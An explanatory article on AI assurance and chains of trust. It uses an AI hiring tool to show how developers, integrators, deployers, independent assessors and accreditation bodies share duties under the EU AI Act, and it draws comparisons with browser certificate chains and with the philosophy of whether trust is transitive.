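# The chain of trust in AI assurance and the role of independent assessors

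## What a chain of trust is

A chain of trust is a series of parties or checks in which confidence in each link depends on the link that vouches for it. The term comes from computer security, where it describes how a web browser decides whether to accept a website. A similar chain is developing around artificial intelligence, though it works more slowly and relies more on people. Companies make statements about an AI system, outside assessors test those statements, and other bodies vouch for the assessors. This work is called AI assurance. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system, process or organisation. AI assurance does this for the question of whether an AI system deserves trust.

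Suppose a logistics company advertises for warehouse supervisors and gets two thousand applications. It uses a hiring tool to score them, and its recruiters interview the fifty people with the highest scores. The tool's vendor pays for access to a general-purpose AI model trained by a larger company and has built its own software around it. The larger company is the developer, the vendor is the integrator and the logistics company is the deployer. An outside assessor has tested the tool, and an accreditation body has confirmed that the assessor is fit to do such tests.

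Now take an applicant whose score was too low. To accept the result as fair, this person would have to believe that:

- the developer described its model honestly, weaknesses included;
- the integrator built what it told its customers it had built, and added no flaw of its own;
- the employer used the tool for a job that suits it;
- the assessor examined this tool, in this version, knew how to test it, and reported what it found;
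- the accreditation body looked hard enough at the assessor;
- somebody keeps the accreditation body honest.

The applicant can check none of this and will probably never see any of the documents. The employer can check only a little more. It can try the tool on last year's applications, but it cannot see how the model was trained.

Developers cannot simply publish all their evidence, because some of it is private, such as users' personal data. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) describes a solution used in several other industries, in which an auditor sees the restricted material and then testifies to whether the company's claims are true. According to the paper, this requires that people trust the auditor and that failing an audit has real consequences. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification, states that developers "cannot earn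 trust through self-attestation". But an outside assessor does not remove the need for trust, since people who rely on the assessment must now trust the assessor. The checking has to stop somewhere, and the link where it stops is the root of trust.

### How a browser accepts a website

A web server has two linked keys, which are very long numbers. It keeps the private key secret and shares the public key openly. Anyone with the public key can check that data was signed with the private key. But a browser that receives a public key from what looks like a bank cannot tell from the key alone who owns it.

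Certificates fill the hole. Mozilla's *CA/FAQ*, a background page from the organisation behind the Firefox browser, explains a certificate as a signed bundle of data that combines a public key with facts about its owner, such as a domain name. The signer is usually a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches that whoever runs the server really controls that domain. The browser then goes through these steps:

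1. The website sends its certificate.
2. The browser computes a hash of the certificate's data, a short string that changes if anyone alters the data. Using the authority's public key, it also recovers the hash that the authority signed. If the two match, the data are as the authority signed them.
3. The browser now needs a reason to accept the authority's key. Often another authority has signed a certificate for that key, so the browser repeats step 2 one level up, perhaps several times.
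4. It reaches a root authority, which signed its own certificate. Anyone can do that, so the signature settles nothing about who the signer is. The browser looks the root up on a list that came with the software. If the root is there, and the list allows it for websites, the browser accepts the site.

The built-in list is the root of trust. The glossary entry for *roots of trust* from NIST, the US standards institute, includes the definition "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure* (Cooper, Dzambasow and colleagues, 2005), a guide for programmers, calls a key of this sort a "trust anchor" and the series of certificates between the anchor and the website a "chain of trust".

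A chain is accepted only if it ends at a root on the list, even when the key and the arithmetic are sound. For example, Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority, created a new root key in September 2025. The major lists do not include it yet, so a chain that ends at the new key is not expected to work with any of them. A chain with the same key and arithmetic works if it continues to an older root that browsers already accept, because that root has signed a certificate for the new key.

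To join Mozilla's list, an authority applies, Mozilla's staff and volunteers discuss the application in public, and the officials in charge of the list accept or refuse it. Mozilla also requires every authority on the list to pass an audit by an independent, qualified auditor at least once a year, and it reserves the right to reject auditors who meet the formal qualifications or accept ones who do not. The chain of trust therefore depends on an institution as well as on mathematics, and that institution relies on outside assessors. As Cooper and colleagues warned, a user "may have little or no idea" how the authorities on the list operate, and a single compromised authority can endanger the whole system.

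### The same chain with people in it

For the hiring tool, the chain starts with a claim by the integrator, for example that an applicant's name has no effect on the score. Evidence supports the claim, an assessor examines the evidence, an accreditation body vouches for the assessor, and a public authority backs the accreditation body. European Accreditation, the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, describes the upper part of the chain the same way, with regulators relying on national accreditation bodies to verify the competence of laboratories, inspectors and certifiers.

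| | Website | Hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | This key belongs to whoever controls this domain | The applicant's name has no effect on the score |
| Evidence | The authority's check on control of the domain | Test results, design documents, records of changes |
| Who vouches for the claim | A certificate authority | An assessor |
| Who vouches for that party | A root authority | An accreditation body |
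| Where checking stops | The browser's built-in list | A public authority |

The last cell is a simplification. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this field, allows an accreditation body to draw its authority from contracts or market acceptance as well as government. When the authority comes from market acceptance, the root of trust is the body's reputation.

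The columns differ mainly in what a check produces. A signature either matches or doesn't, so every browser that does the calculation correctly gets the same answer. An assessor's conclusion is a judgement, and two competent assessors could disagree about the same hiring tool, for example over how large a gap in scores between men and women counts as bias. In *AI Certification*, Kuch and Kirmes of Germany's national accreditation body, DAkkS, acknowledge that the field still lacks agreed, scientifically proven measures of bias in a dataset or robustness in a model, as well as thresholds for both. For complex models such as deep neural networks, they think assessors have to work indirectly, by examining how the organisation manages and monitors the system.

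The browser gets a definite answer, but only to a narrow question. A valid certificate ties a key to a domain name. It doesn't show whether the shop at that address ever ships the goods. The authority had to check that the applicant controlled the domain, and it could have done that badly. The mathematics guarantees only that the authority's statement arrived unaltered. When people doubt an assessor's report on a hiring tool, they usually doubt whether it is right, not whether it arrived unaltered.

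### Who is assessing, and what they do

People in this field classify assessments by who carries them out. ISO/IEC defines a first-party assessment as one by the organisation that provides the thing being assessed, a second-party assessment as one by somebody with a user's interest in it, and a third-party assessment as one by somebody who is independent of the provider and has no user interest. The integrator carries out a first-party assessment when it tests its own hiring tool, and the employer carries out a second-party assessment when it tries the tool before buying.

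The labels describe a party's relation to a particular object, so the integrator is a first party for the tool and a second party for the model it buys to use inside it. An outsider's work has the same label as the client's own if the outsider acts for the client and under its control, so a consultant who runs the integrator's internal audit is doing first-party work. Independence from the vendor is not enough to make an assessor a third party. The standard lists consumer groups, and regulators that enforce product law, among the organisations that represent user interests, so their checks are second-party.

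In *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen (2025) found that people often use the terms auditing, evaluation, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) and assurance interchangeably. The terms are worth distinguishing because each kind of work gives the applicant something different.

Testing means following a set procedure to determine one or more characteristics of a thing. A tester might feed the hiring tool a thousand applications twice, changing only the names between runs, and record how often the score differs. Someone still has to decide whether the resulting number is acceptable.

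Evaluation requires someone to judge whether a system's results are acceptable. The UK government describes it as assessing risks and impacts, for instance by comparing a system with agreed benchmarks. If the score changes for 2% of applications, the evaluator has to work out how that affects a shortlist of fifty and whether an employer should accept it.

In an audit, the auditor systematically examines evidence against criteria fixed beforehand and reports a conclusion. For the hiring tool, the criterion could be the integrator's own promise about names, and the auditor would examine test records, documents and perhaps the software to report how far the integrator keeps it. The UK government's *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of audit. A compliance audit, which comes from accountancy, checks whether an organisation's records and conduct are in order. A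 bias audit, which comes from research on discrimination, tests the system from outside, for example by submitting two equally good CVs, one under a white British-sounding name and one under a South Asian-sounding name. An integrator could pass either and fail the other, so an employer who hears that a tool "has had an audit" should ask which kind it was.

Certification is a third party's formal statement that something meets specified requirements. A certifier could certify the hiring tool as a product, or the integrator's management system, meaning the way the company runs its AI work. The integrator could use the second certificate in its marketing, but that certificate would not cover the tool's scores directly. Kuch and Kirmes hold that only an accredited third party may certify. But the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) found certifications on offer for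 people's competence in AI assurance, none from an organisation that the UK's national accreditation service had accredited.

An accreditation body confirms that an assessor is competent and impartial for a stated kind of work. It does not run or examine the hiring tool itself. EU law ties each accreditation to "a specific conformity assessment activity", so a firm's accreditation to audit information security is not evidence that the firm can test for bias. Similarly, Mozilla marks each root on its list as trusted for websites, email or both, and its software rejects a certificate that relies on a root outside its marked purpose.

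### Two directions at once

So far the chain has run upwards, from tool to assessor to accreditation body to the state. It also runs along the supply chain, and the UK government's 2021 post uses a ready meal as an example. A supermarket selling a branded ready meal and the customer buying it both need to know that it is safe to eat and what went into it. The supermarket cannot tell this by looking at the box, so it relies on standards and assurance further up the supply chain, such as quality management at the manufacturer and agricultural standards at the farm.

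The post also gives the example of an employer who uses an off-the-shelf AI tool for recruitment. It argues that both the employer and the applicants should be able to trust that the tool is safe, and that they may need to know how its makers developed it and which datasets they trained it on. To make this possible, the UK government wants assurance "throughout the supply chain and use of AI systems".

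The rejected applicant therefore depends on two kinds of chain. One runs from the employer through the integrator to the developer. The other should run from each of those companies to an assessor, and from the assessor to whoever vouches for it. Even a well-accredited assessor provides little assurance about the underlying model if it examined only the integrator's software.

The comparison makes AI assurance look more developed than it is, because food has settled standards at each stage. The UK government's 2024 guidance says that without standards "we have advice, not assurance". The government's September 2025 roadmap described the technical standards for AI systems, and for assuring them, as still developing, and judged the market not yet mature enough to benefit fully from accrediting assurance firms. At that point, the upper links of the hiring tool's chain were mostly planned rather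 than in place, at least in the UK.

### How people use the phrase for AI

No standard or law appears to define "chain of trust" for AI. NIST's glossary entry for *chain of trust* collects several definitions from different documents, and none is about AI. One describes how a computer starts up, with each piece of software measuring the next before handing over control. Another concerns a data format for identity-card records. The closest definition, for supply chains in general, describes a level of trust such that each participant adequately protects its own component products, systems and services. That fits the line from developer to integrator to employer fairly well, but it doesn't include an assessor.

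Related terms are used with slightly different meanings. *Accreditation as a root of trust for digital developments* (2024), a statement by the German accreditation body DAkkS for World Accreditation Day, applies "root of trust" to the writing of requirements and their verification by accredited assessors, in AI as well as other fields. Kuch and Kirmes similarly call certificates for AI management systems "the only trust anchor available" for complex AI. Neither is a root in the strict sense, because an accredited assessor has been checked by somebody else and a certificate depends on its certifier. Both texts also come from an organisation that provides accreditation, so their favourable view of it is unsurprising. They seem to mean that these are the most reliable sources of trust available, which may well be true.

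In *For AI to Grow, It Requires an Ethical Approach*, the chip designer Arm instead proposed a "chain of assurance", in which each company in the supply chain states which trust-related issues it considered and how it addressed them. The technology developer reassures the system integrator, the integrator reassures the service provider, and the provider can use both statements to back up what it tells the end user. Arm admits that its diagram is simplified and that one product may involve hundreds of technology developers.

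This chain has two weaknesses. First, a company can make a statement without having solved a problem, because it may have concluded that someone else in the chain was better placed to solve it. With the hiring tool, the developer could leave bias to the integrator, who knows the product, and the integrator could leave it to the employer, who knows the job. Every statement would be honest, but nobody would have dealt with the bias. Arm wants standard forms for the statements, which would at least make such a gap easier to spot. Second, Arm's *The Next Steps for Responsible AI* leaves open whether companies would declare all this themselves or have a third party verify it, though it suggests outside verification for higher-risk uses. If companies only declare it themselves, nobody independent checks any part of the chain.

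The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on such policy, describes a "chain of accountability". In NTIA's *ensure accountability across the AI lifecycle and value chain*, information has to travel both ways. Developers tell deployers what uses they intended, and deployers report back on what they changed and what happened. For instance, the logistics company might notice that applicants with a career break score oddly low. It would tell the integrator, which would tell the developer if the cause was in the model.

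## How duties are divided among developers, integrators and deployers

Each of the three companies behind the hiring tool holds evidence that the other two lack. The developer chose the training data, trained the model and tested it before release, but it probably does not know that a logistics company is using the model to score applicants for warehouse supervisor jobs. The integrator wrote the instructions that turn a CV into a score, decided which parts of an application the model receives, and set the default cut-off. It can test the whole product, but only on applications it has collected or made up. The employer knows which real applicants got an interview, got the job and were still there a year later, and it decides whether its recruiters may overrule a score.

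It seems natural for duties to follow control and knowledge. Schnurr, a professor of information systems who writes for the European regulation think tank CERRE, says in *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* that responsibility should follow "the actors best placed to manage risk". *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, a law journal article, starts from four factors, which are control, foreseeability, benefit and capability.

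The principle works less well when one party controls the system and another is better placed to see its effects. Suppose the developer retires the model version the tool runs on, and the integrator has to move to a newer one. After the switch, applicants who learned English as adults score lower. The developer made the change but could not have foreseen this effect. The employer has the applications and the shortlists, so it could notice the effect, but it cannot alter the model.

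If the duty to test falls on whoever has control, the developer would have to test every release against thousands of uses it has never heard of. If it falls on whoever has the knowledge, the employer would hold it, but the employer's only remedy is to stop using the tool. The integrator seems the best candidate because it can run last year's applications through both versions before it switches. It can do that only if the developer gives notice and the employer shares the applications, so they need a duty to do so.

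### What the EU AI Act asks of each company

The EU's AI Act makes this kind of division a legal requirement. Parts of the Act already apply, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Its main duties for hiring tools start in late 2027.

The Act uses "provider" for whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. For the hiring tool, the developer is therefore the provider of the general-purpose model, and the integrator is the provider of the AI system. That system is "high-risk" because the Act's list of high-risk purposes includes recruitment. The employer, which uses the system under its own authority, is the deployer.

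The integrator has most of the duties. It must run a risk management process, govern the data it uses, write technical documentation, build in record-keeping and human oversight, and make the tool suitably accurate, robust and secure. Before selling the tool, the integrator must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against these requirements, and register it in an EU database. Afterwards, the integrator must monitor the tool and report serious incidents to the authorities.

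The employer's duties, mostly in Article 26, concern use:

- It must follow the integrator's instructions and put oversight in the hands of people with the competence and authority to do it.
- Where it controls the input data, it must make sure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative.
- It must monitor the tool, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell the integrator about risks and serious incidents.
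- It must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide about them.

A rejected applicant may also be entitled to an explanation of the tool's role in the decision. The employer owes that explanation, even though the integrator understands the scoring far better.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, softened the employer's duty to ensure that staff understand AI into a duty to take measures that support such understanding. It also allowed deployers to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The Act had previously given this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. The stated reason for extending it is that a deployer's own actions can cause bias. The employer can therefore look for patterns of bias that only its own records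 would reveal.

The developer's duties towards firms that build on its model are lighter. It must give them documentation that lets them understand what the model can and cannot do and meet their own obligations. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable uses, the technical means of integration, and the type and origin of the training data. The list does not include bias test results, so an integrator that wants to know how names affect the model's output has to negotiate for the developer's results or run the test itself.

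### How an employer can become the provider

These roles can move. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the official online text of the rule as amended in July 2026, lists three events that turn a deployer, or anyone else in the chain, into the provider of a high-risk system:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
2. It makes a "substantial modification" to such a system, which remains high-risk.
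3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk. This includes general-purpose systems.

If the logistics company put the tool on its careers page under its own brand, the first rule would probably apply. The two companies could still agree by contract that the integrator keeps the provider's obligations. The text mentions that option only for rebranding.

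The third rule matters for firms that start from a general assistant. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a company that licenses a general-purpose system and builds a tool on it that ranks CVs. The company becomes a provider because it has given the system a new purpose, even though it hasn't changed the underlying technology. A second company buys a general-purpose assistant for all its staff, and the HR department begins using it to summarise CVs and compare candidates. It is unclear whether this company has also become a provider. A low threshold for provider status would include many ordinary employers, while a high one would let a hiring tool develop inside a company without anyone being responsible for it as a product.

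Substantial modification is harder to judge. The Act defines it as a change that the initial conformity assessment did not foresee, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose that was assessed. Schnurr's example is a retailer that bought a tool for ranking applicants to entry-level jobs. The retailer begins to use it for internal promotions as well, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Together these changes probably count. Schnurr leaves several smaller ones open:

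- using the tool for every job the company advertises;
- retraining it each year on the latest twelve months of applications;
- changing the scoring weights and lowering the cut-off through the vendor's own settings page;
- an update in which the vendor swaps the underlying model.

Whether retraining the tool makes a customer a provider depends largely on what the integrator wrote in its first assessment. If the integrator declared that customers would retrain the tool every year, and assessed the effects, yearly retraining within those limits is not a substantial modification. If it described the tool narrowly, a customer that retrains it every year may become a provider. Schnurr calls this a strategic choice for the provider. It gives the integrator an awkward incentive to describe the tool narrowly, which is less work and leaves more of the risk with its customers.

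Now suppose the logistics company fine-tunes the tool by training the model further on ten years of its own applications and hiring decisions. If past managers favoured men, the tool may learn to do so too. The integrator's assessment did not cover this further training, and the tool's accuracy for different groups has changed. The company has very likely made a substantial modification, which would make it the provider of a high-risk system and require a new conformity assessment. EU guidance on product rules would allow it to reuse tests and documents for anything the change did not affect.

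The organization that fine-tuned the general-purpose model has probably not become its provider as well. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's note, discusses a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original model. Suppose that training took 10^25 operations and the model has 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each fragment of text, fine-tuning on 20 million fragments takes about 1.2 × 10^19 operations. The threshold is more than 250,000 times higher.

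Once the employer becomes the provider, the integrator is no longer the provider of that system, but it must still help. Under the 2026 amendments, this means, where relevant, handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. A supplier is exempt if it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. This exception suits the seller of a general assistant but hardly fits a vendor whose product was a hiring tool from the start.

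Because the employer made the change, this division of duties closely matches who has control, but it poorly matches who has knowledge. An HR department that has never built a model now carries the heaviest duties in the chain and has to rely on the cooperation rule to get the knowledge it lacks. Schnurr also points out that the Act does not appear to require the employer to tell the integrator about the modification, and an integrator that doesn't know about it cannot warn against it.

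### What has to travel, and what contracts do to it

The integrator needs the developer to tell it about the model's weaknesses, how it performed in tests, and when a new version is coming. The employer needs the integrator to provide instructions, the kinds of jobs and applicants it tested, and any groups for which the scores are less reliable. The integrator also needs to hear about incidents and about customers who use the tool for jobs it was never meant for. The Act requires the employer to report problems to the integrator, but reporting from the integrator to the developer depends mainly on their contract.

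Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. In *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in March that European Parliament officials had provisionally agreed to extend cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and to make breaches punishable. The amended article names AI models among the supplies that need a written agreement.

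An agreement of this kind assumes that the two companies know each other, but often they don't. The integrator may rent the model through a cloud company, or build on an assistant whose maker uses someone else's model. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) compares two arrangements. In the first, the integrator deals separately with every supplier, including those it cannot identify. In the second, each company deals only with its direct supplier, which collects what it needs from its own supplier. Schnurr prefers the second because it follows existing contracts. Schnurr would also limit the duty to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system.

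The proposal is practical, but information that passes through several companies can lose detail at each of them. Schnurr also acknowledges that the Act largely does not specify what suppliers further up the chain owe one another. The proposal would suit large suppliers. CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or gave input to the series in which the paper appeared, though Schnurr writes in a personal capacity.

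Suppliers can also reasonably complain that thousands of customers could send them more questionnaires than they can handle. Schnurr argues that each request should relate to a specific legal obligation, and that a provider may ask for more information about inputs that have a greater effect on the system's risks. By that standard, the integrator could ask the developer for a lot of information about the model that produces the scores, but could ask very little of the company that supplies its calendar software.

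Some of the information requested will be secret. Schnurr suggests publishing general facts, sharing sensitive ones under confidentiality agreements, and sending the most sensitive to a regulator or a trusted third party. Article 25 does not itself provide for sharing information with a trusted third party, so the companies would have to write this into their contract.

Contracts can add duties that the Act leaves out, such as giving notice before a model changes, providing a contact for technical questions, or passing incident reports up the supply chain. They can also weaken the Act's protections. A confidentiality clause might stop the integrator from telling the employer about a weakness that the developer disclosed. A developer can also ban high-risk use in its terms and then refuse to answer questions about hiring. The article's exception for such bans covers help to a company that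 has turned a system into a high-risk one. The rule on written agreements has no matching exception, so the effect of a ban there is uncertain. Schnurr would let suppliers rule out high-risk use unless they marketed the product for it or knowingly accepted it. Without that limit, a supplier could use its terms to avoid the duty while still selling to recruiters.

### Models that come without a contract

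Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer may never speak to the integrator or know that it exists. Article 25 exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools from the written agreement, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models. Read literally, the article requires the developer of an open general-purpose model to have a written agreement with every company that builds a high-risk system on it. Schnurr reads the article as imposing no such duty without a direct contract. The Act also exempts developers of most open-source models from supplying documentation to firms that build on them; the exception is models that pose what it calls systemic risk.

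In practice the integrator gets only what the developer chose to publish, but it gains control over the model. It can keep one version for as long as it likes, which prevents the surprise update in the earlier example, and it can test the model as thoroughly as it wants. However, testing cannot give it a reliable account of the training data, and the developer cannot recall a faulty model once people have copied it. A digital signature can help show that a file is the one the developer released.

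The websites that host these models could help. CERRE (2025) says the Act "barely contemplates" cloud and model platforms, even though these influential intermediaries could be pivotal for monitoring risks and sharing information. A hosting site could, for example, warn everyone who had downloaded a model with a newly discovered fault.

### What people inside the chain report

Arm's proposal raised the possibility that every company might honestly leave a problem to the next one. There is now some evidence that people in these companies recognise the pattern. For *Unpacking Trust Dynamics in the LLM Supply Chain* (2025), Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 71 people at 12 private organisations about their work with large language models. Of these, 48 worked at two companies that provide such models or services, and most of the others worked for customers in fields such as banking,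 insurance, pharmaceuticals and hardware. In interviews lasting thirty minutes to an hour, the interviewers asked about daily work and relations with other firms, and followed up on trust only when a participant raised it.

Balayn and colleagues report that unclear responsibilities led people to believe wrongly that others had already done certain checks. A product manager at one provider described the resulting assumption that a risk is "someone else's problem down the line", and said that when this isn't true, the problem never gets addressed. Trust also runs from provider to customer. A support agent at a provider said that customers testing early versions ought to learn the product's limits first. The sessions left no time for this, so the provider trusted the customer to explain them.

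Customers often judged a supplier's language model by their past experience with the supplier. One engineer said that the company would not have been comfortable adopting the model without years of good experience with the supplier's earlier software. Five product managers were reassured that other customers trusted the same service or supplier, or used language models at all. None of this is evidence of how the model behaves. A product manager at a customer firm seemed to recognize this and wondered whether the attitude should be "trust but verify".

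Some people relied on products or companies they did not trust, because they had no alternative or because competitors were moving fast. So the logistics company's purchase of the hiring tool does not show that anyone there believed the vendor's claims.

Balayn and colleagues, several of whom work for ServiceNow, which sells software of this type, recruited interviewees through their own professional network. They interviewed no developers of the underlying foundation models, so the study leaves out the top of the chain. It cannot show how common misplaced trust is or how often it led to a worse product. However, people on both sides of a sale described the mechanism, which suggests it is real.

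*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the innovation company Plexal and Oxford University's cyber security capacity centre (GCSCC), reports a small survey of participants before a workshop the two organisations ran. The 18 respondents came from 13 organisations, so some shared an employer. Fourteen (78%) said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain, and five (28%) said it had changed vendors because of trust or compliance problems.

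Their list of "grey zones", where control or accountability is split or unclear, is more useful than the percentages. It includes models rented over the internet, outsourced data labelling, and AI tools that employees use without permission, as when a recruiter pastes CVs into a private chatbot account. No contract covers that use, and both the integrator and the employer's compliance staff may be unaware of it.

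### Whether anyone is left answering for the result

The objection to dividing duties is that each party can then blame another. If the rejected applicant complains, the employer can say it followed the instructions, the integrator can say the employer lowered the cut-off, and the developer can say its terms never allowed use for hiring, and all three could be right.

One option is to name a single responsible party. The Act does roughly this for each high-risk system, since the old provider no longer counts as the provider once a new one takes over. A regulator then knows which company to approach first. But that company may be the one least able to do the work, as with the employer that fine-tuned its tool. Naming one company per system also leaves no one responsible for what happens between systems.

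Schnurr illustrates the second problem with a hospital example. One AI system estimates the risk of an operation for each patient. Another monitors patients on the ward afterwards and sets its alarm thresholds partly from that estimate. The first system's provider releases a planned update that makes it more accurate for elderly people. The second system, though unchanged, may now perform worse because its makers validated it on the old estimates. Each system has a provider and neither has undergone a substantial modification, yet no one is clearly responsible for the combination. The same could happen if the employer fed the hiring tool's scores into another vendor's interview software.

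The other reply is to make duties joint, so that each company is responsible for the whole result and gains nothing by blaming another. This gives every company a reason to check the others' work. It could also lead to the problem the product manager described, where each company assumes that another has run the test. How well joint duties work depends partly on who pays when something goes wrong, which is a question for liability law.

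The two replies can be combined by naming one party for each task and giving the others a specific duty to supply what that party needs. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents an assurance framework, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, with a responsibility matrix that could help with this. The matrix has the stages of an AI project along one side and six roles along the other: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and affected communities. Each cell is for recording how far a role is involved at a given stage. The paper leaves the cells blank because the right entries differ from system to system. An assessor uses the matrix to decide whom to question about what.

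The roles mostly describe people within a project, and "deployer" has a different meaning from the one in EU law, since it includes testers and system integrators. Three of the six experts whom Kim and colleagues consulted suggested changes for companies that use somebody else's model, such as adding "integrators". For the hiring tool, a version with companies in place of job roles might look like this:

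| Stage | Who answers for it | What the others must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to score applicants at all | Employer | Integrator: the tool's known limits |
| Choosing the model's training data | Developer | Integrator: the intended use, if the developer offers to adapt the model |
| Building the scoring | Integrator | Developer: documentation and notice of new versions |
| Testing before use | Integrator | Developer: test results. Employer: past applications |
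| Use and monitoring | Employer | Integrator: instructions, logs and help with odd results |

If the employer fine-tunes the tool, the employer replaces the integrator in the fourth row, and the integrator's knowledge of the tool moves to the last column.

Kim and colleagues tried their framework on two real systems, one that labelled business documents and one that helped a public agency allocate housing support. In one project, the team had not properly consulted the intended users at the start, and a designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". Several people held more than one role, which complicates any grid that assigns duties by role. Staff had also left both projects and taken knowledge with them, so a person named in such a grid may no longer be available to explain what they did.

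## When trust passes from one link to the next

Suppose that the logistics company receives a report in which an assessor concludes that applicants' names do not affect their scores. To rely on that conclusion, the company has to accept an argument with four premises:

1. The evidence that the developer and the integrator gave the assessor is true.
2. The assessment was valid for this use, which is scoring applicants for warehouse supervisor jobs.
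3. The assessor was competent and honest.
4. The system has not changed since the assessment.

If all four premises hold, the company may rely on the tool in this respect. Each can fail while the others hold. For example, an honest and skilled assessor might examine accurate records of a tool that the integrator replaces a month later, or test the tool only on applications for office jobs. Accreditation mainly supports the premise about the assessor, so someone else has to establish most of the argument, even when the accreditation body is very good.

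Small doubts about each premise add up quickly. The following numbers are invented. Say the evidence is true with probability 0.95. Given true evidence, the assessment fits this use with probability 0.8. Given both of those, the assessor is competent and honest with probability 0.9, and given all three, the system is unchanged with probability 0.9. The probability that the whole argument holds is

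0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.62.

The argument fails more than a third of the time, even though none of the four numbers looks alarming on its own. The tool may be biased less often than that, because a tool can be fair even if the report on it is out of date. For example, if the tool were fair whenever the premises held and in half of the other cases, it would be fair with probability 0.81.

The calculation also shows where more checking would help most. Proving the evidence beyond doubt would raise the total only from 0.62 to 0.65. Raising the fit between assessment and use from 0.8 to 0.95 would bring it to 0.73. The employer could help improve that fit by giving the assessor past applications it has received to use in its tests.

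The probabilities have to be conditional because the premises can fail together. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes an anonymous whistleblower's allegations that Delve, a startup that automates compliance work, fabricated evidence for security audits and sent its customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the reports. Delve denies this, saying that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates. If the accusations are true, hundreds of companies may be relying on reports in which the evidence was false and the assessor did not check it. A customer who expected the auditor to notice poor evidence would have had no protection.

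### Whether trust is transitive

A relation is transitive if it passes along a chain. For example, if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C. A chain of trust seems to need trust to be transitive, so that if an employer trusts the accreditation body and the accreditation body trusts the assessor, the employer thereby trusts the assessor.

According to a Columbia University computer security slide, *Transitive Trust*, if A trusts B and B trusts C, then A trusts C, often without knowing it. Christianson and Harbison took the opposite view in *Why isn't trust transitive?* (1997). They worried about systems in which B can add to the list of things A trusts.

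The disagreement is smaller than it looks if we separate trust from reliance, as Christianson (2013) does in *Living in an Impossible World*. If Alice relies on Bob and Bob relies on Carol, then Alice relies on Carol, whether she knows it or not. Christianson defines trust as a rule for forming beliefs: Alice trusts Bob about some statement X if believing that Bob says X leads her to believe X. Trusting Bob in this sense doesn't by itself mean that Alice trusts Carol. Anyone who relies on a chain is therefore exposed to mistakes made anywhere along it, even without a good reason to believe the people who made them.

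In Christianson's example, Bob recommends Carol's garage to Alice because he has had excellent service there. Bob is honest and right about the service he received. But Carol took special care over his car because she is attracted to him, so Alice gets a worse deal. Something similar could happen with the hiring tool if the integrator spent weeks adjusting it for a large, well-known customer, and the logistics company then bought the standard version on that customer's recommendation.

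More formally, trust can also fail to pass along a chain because two people may understand the same words differently. Christianson splits trust into trust in competence (if Bob believes X, then X is true) and trust in honesty (if Bob says X, then he believes it). Suppose Alice hears Carol say X. Alice might reason that Bob trusts Carol, so he would believe X if he had heard her, and that Bob is competent, so X is true. This argument for transitivity never uses Bob's honesty, and Christianson shows that it fails because Carol's words may mean one thing to Alice and another to Bob. In the counterexample, Carol keeps a backup of Bob's secret key and gives Alice a message for him that appears to contain it. Bob knows that the message means Carol has destroyed the key. Alice now has a false belief, although Bob has told her nothing.

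Assessment reports can mislead in the same way without any secret code. The integrator may know from discussing the test with the assessor that "no significant difference in scores" refers to English-language CVs for office jobs. The employer may read the same sentence and assume it applies to its warehouse jobs.

Some philosophers are more favourable to transitivity. Alfano, in *Normative trust as an equivalence relation*, suggests that trust is transitive when it functions as it ought to. But in *The Topology of Communities of Trust*, Alfano calls this a demanding ideal that few communities meet, and says those that do tend to be small, with three to about fifteen members. The supply chains that Balayn and colleagues studied involved more than five organisations and at least twenty people. Nobody in such a chain is likely to know everyone else well enough for the ideal to apply.

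### Trusted to do what?

In Christianson's definition, Alice always trusts Bob *about* something. Bruce Schneier, a security writer quoted in the paper, would trust one friend with a $10,000 loan but not with a baby, and another with the baby but not the house key. An assessor who is reliable on security may be unreliable on fairness. To judge whether outsiders can steal applicants' data, an assessor examines passwords, access rights and software flaws. To judge whether the scores disadvantage women, an assessor needs comparable groups of applicants, statistics and some knowledge of the job. Good work on security is at most weak evidence of skill at assessing fairness. The customers who judged a supplier's language model by their experience with its earlier software relied on similarly weak evidence.

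Open Measure's *Trust Transitivity (Dictionary Entry)* quotes research that distinguishes trust in a person from trust in that person's recommendations. A friend who cannot fix a tap may still know a good plumber. Similarly, the employer needs an accreditation body to be good at recognising assessors who test hiring tools well, even if the body could not test the tools well itself.

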